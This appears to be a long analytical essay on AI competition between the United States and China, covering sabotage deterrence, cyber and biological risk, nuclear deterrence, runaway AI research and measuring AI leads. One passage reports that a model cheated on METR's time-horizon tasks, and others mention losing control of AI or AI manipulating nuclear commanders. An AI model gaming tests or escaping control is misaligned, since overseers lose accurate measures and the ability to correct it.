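The difference in how much a state stands to lose seems at least as important. A nuclear threat can deter a state even when it is rather unlikely to be carried out, because the loss would be so large, while sabotage has to be nearly certain to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading state gets 50 by holding back, 90 by winning dominance, and 45 if rivals sabotage its bid, because it has wasted some money. The bid is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in nine, so sabotage has to work about 89% of the time to deter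 it. If rivals instead threatened a nuclear attack that would leave the state at −500, a 7% chance that they would carry it out would be enough.

Sabotage might make the leader lose its lead as well as money. If a rival overtook it during the delay and left it with only 20, it would need a 43% chance of getting through. MAIM therefore works best between states that are close together in the race, where a setback could put the leader behind. A state with a long lead has less to fear from a six-month delay.

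Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows American development in the way its supporters expect. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to end in a major war.

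These are one researcher's estimates, and they cover cyberattacks and anything more severe, so they don't directly contradict Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. Still, experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion, and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

### Exposed or protected

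The dispute over MAIM bears on how to build and guard data centres, which governments and companies are deciding now. Delaney says someone who wants MAIM to work might favour putting them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the tightest security, so that rivals can see what is going on. The RAND study that Clark quotes instead favours dispersed, protected and duplicated data centres, so that a preventive attack would achieve little and rivals would not be tempted to launch one.

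In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy based on resilience. They argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

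Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, which lowers *D* in Powell's condition. But a rival might also think the leader is preparing to rush to superintelligence once nobody can interrupt it, which would raise the rival's estimate of *R′*. This is another example of the security dilemma. The most dangerous period could be after the leader has announced its protective measures but before it has finished them, because the rival would then have a reason to act before they were complete.

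### When both sides sabotage anyway

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make most sabotage unnecessary. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China in which the threat may not be enough. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

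To see how this can happen, suppose that sabotage costs the saboteur 5, costs the victim 30, and is worth 10 to the saboteur because it has a weaker rival. Each side gains 5 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. When both do it, each ends up 25 worse off than if neither had. (The figures are invented.)

A threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well, and MAIM may not meet this condition. If China would benefit from sabotaging American AI whether or not the United States was trying to dominate it, the United States would gain nothing by holding back. MAIM therefore requires the drawbacks or risks of sabotage to be large enough that states save it for real bids for dominance, but small enough that others believe they would use it.

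Root then adds powerful new weapons that might follow from AGI, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and repeated play to the game, and each makes competition fiercer. The effect of repetition is surprising because in Abraham and colleagues' model it made restraint easier, by allowing a country to punish a rival that broke an agreement. The reason may be that successful sabotage weakens the victim's ability to punish, so the side that strikes early has less to fear in later rounds. But like Roussel and colleagues, Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the game includes growing risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with goals of their own.

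### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the threat of attack to argue against racing to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

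If Beijing understands what superintelligence would do, it will see an American project as a threat to its existence and have reason to stop it. China might not act if it failed to grasp the technology's importance, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. China might also hold off because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States might lose.

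Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race. They think it might still gamble that a limited attack would stay limited. (They call such an attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.)

The same assumptions make the technology more dangerous to its owner. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the country that built it, if that country lost control. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. The faster it improves, the less time there is to learn how to control it. Even if the government stayed in control, whoever commanded the system would have unprecedented power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, particularly after a fast, secret project.

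A supporter of racing could reasonably answer the concern about war by saying that American nuclear weapons might protect the project until it was finished. In the example with 100 to divide, a laggard that saw a 60% chance of a decisive lead kept the peace once it faced a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. This answer relies on nuclear deterrence throughout the race while expecting AI to defeat it at the end. That isn't contradictory, but deterrence would be most likely to fail in the last months, when China was most certain of what was coming. The answer also doesn't address the risk of losing control of the AI or the question of who would command it at home.

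Someone who doesn't believe in a decisive advantage can accept Katzke and Futerman's whole argument and still build AI quickly for other reasons. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological lead. But China may be unable to tell which the Americans are pursuing.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, with the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could check that nobody had one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say military and civilian AI are so intertwined that checking an agreement would expose military and commercial secrets.

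Both views could be partly right, since it may be easier to notice an enormous computing project than to find out what it is for. But the leading companies already run such projects for commercial reasons. If superintelligence emerged from one of those, rather than from a separate government programme, inspectors would have to do the intrusive checking that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse.

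## Whether AI would give attackers or leaders a decisive advantage

It matters whether these beliefs are true, because better information would calm a government that wrongly fears a rival's lead in AI but further alarm one whose fear is justified. The answer may differ by domain. For example, AI could make computer networks easier to attack without making nuclear submarines easier to find.

### Software flaws and who finds them

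Even before AI became good at hacking, scholars disagreed about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in cyberspace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes them as leaning towards offence without a consensus, and examines only whether AI might shift the current balance towards offence or defence.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model a contest in which an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. The attacker wants flaws that the defender has missed, since the defender will repair any that it finds. Suppose the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If the two search independently, the defender will have found a share *D*/*N* of the attacker's flaws, so the attacker can expect to be left with

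*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If there are 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 2, the attacker will have found, on average, 1.6 that the defender hasn't. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 if each finds 8 and to zero if each finds all 10. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, but eventually helps the defender, because it has found most of the flaws. AI that makes searching easier has the same effect as more effort on both sides, so it could favour attackers for a time and defenders after that.

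How long that takes depends partly on how fast programmers add new flaws, since the defender has to find old ones faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that AI tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, both sides use the same tool and find the same five flaws, so once the defender fixes them, the attacker has none left.

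The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every machine. The table extends the example to an organisation that installs repairs for only half of the flaws that defenders find. (This extension is not in the paper.)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Attacker keeps, if the organisation makes every repair | Attacker keeps, if it makes half of them |
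|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

An organisation that makes half the repairs always becomes less safe when attackers and defenders both get better tools. The same AI could therefore make a bank safer and a small hospital less safe, even if both use the same software.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, reached a similar view before today's models existed. She thinks attackers seem to have the advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and defenders manage their systems badly. A well-run organisation checks software before using it, keeps scanning and updating it, and, unlike an attacker, has full access to its own systems. In her view, it makes sense to ask whether offence has the advantage only for a particular operation between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole.

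Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. Much of the expense went into learning how the machinery worked, which engineers know from experience and rarely write down. Such attacks could still happen, because both sides valued the Iranian programme far more than they spent on attacking or protecting it.

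Slayton found that most of the cost for both attackers and defenders was skilled labour. AI can now supply some of that labour very cheaply, but it is less clear whether AI can supply knowledge that exists only in the heads of a few engineers.

### What the 2026 network tests found

The best public evidence on how well AI attacks networks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds simulated company networks, called "ranges", and gives a model a goal such as taking control of one. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the easiest of the three ranges below, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

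| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
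| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, though it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, no one tried to stop the attack, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model was also the first to finish Cooling Tower.

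Spending more on computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models on two cyber ranges and found that each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder and spent five months building it with stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it did not deliberately include a way to break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened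 cyber range* (2026).

AISI lists many reasons to interpret this result cautiously. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. A standard Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a network setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range also had no cloud services, which most real companies depend on.

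The result may understate the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling it "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human guide could help the models do better. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

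Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation earlier. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

All of these tests measure how good AI is at attacking. The offence-defence balance also depends on what the defender could have achieved with the same money, which none of the tests measured. A $168 attack that succeeded might have failed if the network's owner had first spent $168 having the same model look for weaknesses.

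### Defenders with the same tools

There is some evidence that this would work. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. In the final of an American government contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla seems to be moving towards the stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where extra effort favours the defender, though nobody knows how many flaws are left.

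However, finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Many were in projects with few staff or no paid staff. Even after a repair is written, every organisation that uses the software has to install the repair.

In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI automation will help defenders more than attackers. He thinks AI is bad at the creative deception of people and systems that attackers need, but good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data, which defenders need. The Zero Energy result is evidence against part of this argument, because the models came up with new techniques without help. But it doesn't test his point about deception, because nobody was there to deceive. A range with a capable security team would be a much better test.

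Even if Maschmeyer is right about well-defended networks, many organisations don't have a security team. After the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, watch their systems continuously, and disconnect old systems they can't update. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency admitted none of this advice is new. A local council with two technicians and a payroll system from 2009, for example, presumably knows the advice already, but it can't afford to replace the system and has to keep paying staff while the system is disconnected.

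Such organisations don't have long to prepare. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models that anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't withdraw it. These models are also cheaper to use. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with a leading closed model, about $46 with one Chinese model and $1.19 with another, although the cheapest model didn't get as far.

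Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch did not cause the predicted catastrophe. Since then, The Jakarta Post has reported separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that attackers are using AI, but governments suffered serious cyberattacks long before it, so a few cases are weak evidence about whether the balance between attackers and defenders has moved.

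### Biology

In biology, the fear is that AI will let people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They let 77 of the novices use AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 2.6.

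So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also took place in the summer of 2025. Developers had released several generations of stronger models by the end of 2026, and no comparable trial has tested them. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

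The result gives no reassurance about current models, and biology may not have followed the same path as hacking. A model can try an attack on a simulated network thousands of times and see immediately whether each attempt worked, but a novice in a laboratory waits days to find out that the cells have died, and may not know why.

If AI did remove these obstacles, defenders would struggle. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Western regulators first authorised one for general use in December. Most of the time went on testing and manufacturing, which AI speeds up less than design. Measures that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, could be in place before an attack, but someone has to pay for them when there is no outbreak.

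Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing risky data before training. AISI reported in October 2026 that this works well for open protein models, but that users may undo it with further training. None of this gives the leading country much of an advantage. A contagious disease can spread back to whoever released it, which makes it more useful to someone who doesn't care about surviving than to a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

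### Nuclear deterrents

To have a decisive strategic advantage, the leader in AI must be able to dominate even countries with nuclear weapons, which takes more than better hacking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be enough. He expected superintelligence to fit decades of military research into a few years. Better sensors might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage nuclear forces before anyone noticed, and missile defences might stop any missiles that were left. He compared the result with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's army in a ground war that lasted a hundred hours.

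Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues emphasises this kind of difference. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. AI that made its owner rich and gave it an excellent army would not change this unless the owner could also destroy the other side's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of those that survived.

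An attacker using AI for a first strike would have to find and destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same moment. Suppose the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To have a 99% chance, it would need a 99.9% chance against each one. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a very intelligent system would struggle to estimate how likely it was to succeed. Decoys would make the task harder. He cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors might be impossible for any computer.

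The outcomes may not be independent, though. A new kind of sensor that found one submarine would probably find the others, so the chance of destroying all ten could be close to the chance of destroying one. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore less far-fetched than multiplying the chances makes it seem. The attacker would still risk its cities by relying on a sensor it had never used in war.

AI could break into the command networks that carry the order to retaliate. Fearon proposes isolating these networks more strictly than countries do now and keeping simple backups. The disruption from an attack would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the victim recovered. He admits he has no answer if AI could manipulate the people who run the system or the country's leaders. He thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest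 problems in such a world.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the difficulty of missile defence with missiles fired at a warship. If 100 missiles face 200 interceptors, two for each missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time, 4 missiles get through on average. If both sides double their numbers, 8 get through. More spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker, however much they spend. Better interceptors would help the defender. If each worked 95% of the time, the average number of missiles getting through would fall from 4 to 0.25. But the attacker could add 900 decoys that the defender can't tell from the real missiles. The 200 interceptors would then cover only a fifth of the targets, and about 81 of the 100 missiles would get through. Missiles can also change course unpredictably, and Fearon notes that countries have other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia has been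 developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Most of these responses take time. A country can send more existing submarines to sea within weeks, but building a new one takes years. Aschenbrenner's claim depends on the leader moving from discovery to working weapons before its rivals can adapt. Fearon doubts it could, because even a brilliant design needs factories, supplies, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions on which people disagree. That objection would be weaker if AI also ran the factories, as Aschenbrenner expects it eventually will. But the first such factories would be large and visible, so rivals would have some warning.

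Fearon's case is stronger for any AI that exists or seems close, because the leader has to succeed at everything while the rival only has to keep a few weapons. He accepts that AI could make retaliation less certain if countries left their forces as they are, and that efforts to restore that certainty could be expensive and dangerous. A country may well start such efforts before anyone knows whether the threat is real.

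AI could still matter in smaller wars. Fearon thinks the first country to use AI for targeting might seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a possible case. He guesses that the technology will favour defence once both sides have it, since an advancing army has to expose itself to better-aimed fire.

### Whether a lead in AI research runs away

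Aschenbrenner's argument, like the dominance doctrine described by Amadori and colleagues, holds only if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling in the efficiency of AI software provides twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling also takes more work than the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If it takes 1.5 times as much, twice as many researchers finish it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9 and the one after that under 7, and efficiency would grow without limit within four years. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19.

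In the runaway case, a rival can follow the same path as the leader, always six months behind, and still lose badly. The leader's software would be about one and a half times as efficient as the rival's after 12 months and about 14 times as efficient after 45 months.

A shortage of chips could prevent runaway AI progress, because researchers need chips to run experiments and better software doesn't make more of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for such a shortage, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They found that researchers could replace chips quite easily under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all under another that accounted for the growing size of the most important experiments. The historical data therefore don't settle whether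 runaway progress is possible.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in its own AI progress and reports that it has not found one. Although AI writes much of the companies' software, one would expect this result if the rest of the work has not sped up. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double its speed.

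Companies' impressions of their own speed are also unreliable. In a trial published by METR, a research organisation, in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to want outside checks on any company's claim, including Anthropic's.

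Nor does faster progress show that AI is causing it. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models beat even that. But the companies were also buying many more chips and hiring more people. (How to score such models is itself in dispute.)

Doubling the pace of work would matter even without runaway acceleration if only the leader could do it. A company that started six months ahead and worked twice as fast as its rival would be eighteen months ahead after a year, measured by how long the rival would need at its old pace to reach the leader's current position. If the rival got equally good tools within a few months, the lead would grow much less.

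### Copying and theft

So far, rivals have got equally good tools fairly quickly. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in 2026. But it cautions that open models may not match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A joint British and American test later found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading American ones.

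A follower can learn from published research, hire people who know the methods, or train its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A leader can limit such copying by keeping its best models to itself, but it then loses the revenue from selling them.

Theft would close the gap faster. A model is a file, and whoever steals it gets the results of all the owner's training up to that day. In the runaway example, a thief who took the leader's model in month 45 would erase a fourteenfold disadvantage at once. The model would soon be out of date, so the thief would have to keep stealing, and would need chips to run what it stole. If the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates, China could run only about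 a sixteenth as many copies of the same model. Theft would give China equally good AI researchers but far fewer of them, so the American lead would start to grow again.

Copying erodes a lead in knowledge much more than a lead in chips. If progress comes mostly from ideas, leads will probably stay short. A lasting lead is more plausible if progress depends on running enormous numbers of AI researchers and experiments, but then the supply of chips also limits how fast the leader can advance.

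### A verdict for each domain

| Domain | Does AI favour attackers over defenders? | Does it give the leader a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Probably yes for now against badly run organisations; unclear against well-run ones, and it may later favour defence | No; an advantage of months, unless progress becomes much faster |
| Biology | Probably, if AI gives novices real practical help, which nobody has shown for current models | No |
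| Nuclear weapons | No; retaliation should survive, provided that countries adapt their forces | Very unlikely with a lead of months |
| AI research | Does not apply | Not so far; possible if AI takes over most research and chips don't hold it back |

The belief that AI favours attackers is best supported in cyber and biology, where leading in AI brings the least lasting benefit. The belief that a leader could gain a decisive advantage depends almost entirely on AI research accelerating itself. Even if that happened, the leader would still have to turn better software into weapons that work against a nuclear power on first use.

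## Why an AI lead is hard to measure and what the uncertainty does

A lead of a few months is very unlikely to let anyone dominate a nuclear power, but a longer one might. A government that fears a rival's AI therefore needs to know how far ahead the rival is. Satellites eventually let American analysts count Soviet missiles, but satellite images can't show how good an AI model is. Analysts have to work from test scores, guess what companies haven't released, and estimate what a better model would do for an economy or an army.

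### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test puts an AI into small puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

The set-ups differ in what the model retains between turns. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, software features designed by OpenAI preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense the conversation when it gets long. The set-up affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7%, well above its score at maximum effort in the standard set-up.

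The standard score is better for comparing companies, but a worried rival would want to know the higher score, which shows what the model can do with tools built for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. Many news reports compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard set-up, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the standard set-up for both models, the rise was 55 points instead of 92.

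Even Sol's score was in dispute. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the low result puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. The score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, again for keeping reasoning and condensing conversations. If a developer can be puzzled by its own model's result, a foreign intelligence service will probably have more trouble interpreting it.

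METR (2026) had a different problem measuring Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and the result depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
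| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR regards none of these figures as robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by the usual scoring rule, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's measured time horizon is about 24 times longer. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China.

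More than one rule for scoring cheating is defensible. Someone who wants to use the model for legitimate work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about an attack might not, because much of hacking consists of finding unintended ways to reach a goal. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Most estimates give the American lead over China in months. Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one index, estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index report instead used ratings based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. It reported that the American lead in these ratings had shrunk from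 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, on a combined index | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best American and Chinese models, across dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Best American and Chinese models, by people's votes | 1.7% in February 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model and best model of any kind, on a combined index | About 3 months on average, as of late 2025 |
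| AISI | Best open and closed models, at hacking | 4 to 7 months in 2026 |

The Stanford figure is a percentage of a rating whose zero point is arbitrary, so its small size doesn't show that the lead is negligible. The top models scored nearly 1,400 on the scale used at the time, so a 1.7% lead was roughly 24 points. With that lead, the leading model would win about 53 votes in 100. Most voters also ask everyday questions, which two good models may answer equally well even if only one could break into a well-defended network.

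The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States. The best Chinese models have mostly been open, but American companies such as Meta have also released open models, which helps explain why Epoch AI found a shorter lag for open models than for Chinese ones. AISI looked only at hacking, where a model may be further behind than it is at writing or mathematics.

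The same gap in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI's estimated doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can handle, for example, fell from 8 months to 4.7. Taking the midpoints of AISI's ranges, open models were 8 months behind the leaders in 2025 and 5.5 months behind in 2026. At the older pace, an 8-month lag means handling tasks half as long as the leader's, while at the newer pace, a 5.5-month lag means handling tasks about 44% as long. Open models may therefore have got closer to the leaders in time while falling slightly further behind in what they could do.

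So people can use the same real figures to support opposite conclusions. An official who wants to loosen export controls can say that China has nearly caught up and the controls have failed, while one who wants to tighten them can say that the lead is too small to risk. Participants at a 2025 conference on AI and international politics made the more basic criticism that the "AGI race" is ill-defined. They also heard that definitions of AGI are vague and keep shifting (Perry World House, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, 2025).

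### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All these estimates compare models that outsiders have been able to use or test. Companies finish models some time before releasing them, and sometimes release them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American companies hold a finished model for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies for one. A gap of six and a half months between public models would then be a gap of nine and a half months between the laboratories. If the delays were reversed, the real gap would be only three and a half months. The error could easily be half as large as the lead.

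A company's silence about its models is hard to interpret. It has reason to show off a strong model, because that attracts customers and investors, and reason to hide it, because rivals could copy it. If a company releases nothing for six months, an outsider can't tell whether the work has failed or has gone so well that the company is keeping the model for its own research. In the second case, the hidden model may be helping to build the next one, which would make the company's lead grow faster while outsiders see less of it.

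Some inputs are easier to observe, including chip purchases, data centres and electricity use. In a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that much of the important progress lies elsewhere, in data, private code and closed computing clusters. Two companies with equally large data centres may also use them differently, one to train a new model and the other to serve customers.

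### From a better model to power

A government could know exactly how good a rival's best model was without knowing how much power it would bring. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that standard tests are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They wanted to know whether AI can automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

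In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is close or already exists and asks how it would affect the balance between the United States and China. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The system would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

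He describes five ways that AGI could change the balance: faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Not all of these favour the country that develops AGI first. That country could end up weaker if it lost control of its AI, and if the AI put millions of people out of work, it might have to spend its new wealth on keeping order.

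A slightly worse model can bring more benefit if people use it for more of their work. In an invented example, the American model cuts the time office work takes by 30%, but companies use it for only a fifth of that work, so the country saves 6% of its office time. The Chinese model cuts the time by only 25%, but companies use it for two-fifths of the work, so China saves 10%. A ranking of models would put the United States ahead even though China gained more.

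Armies add further delays. A model that plans supply routes well is of little use until officers trust it, it is connected to the army's records, and the army has enough trucks to carry the supplies. OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that broad technological advances and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If so, building factories and power stations over the next ten years may matter more than having the best model this month.

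Wide use of AI could also turn a small lead into a lasting one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader's businesses improve their AI by learning from its use, and their profits pay for more hardware. If these effects are strong enough, even a modest lead keeps growing, whether or not AI speeds up AI research. The follower catches up if ideas spread quickly or investment is slow to adjust. Both outcomes were common across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions.

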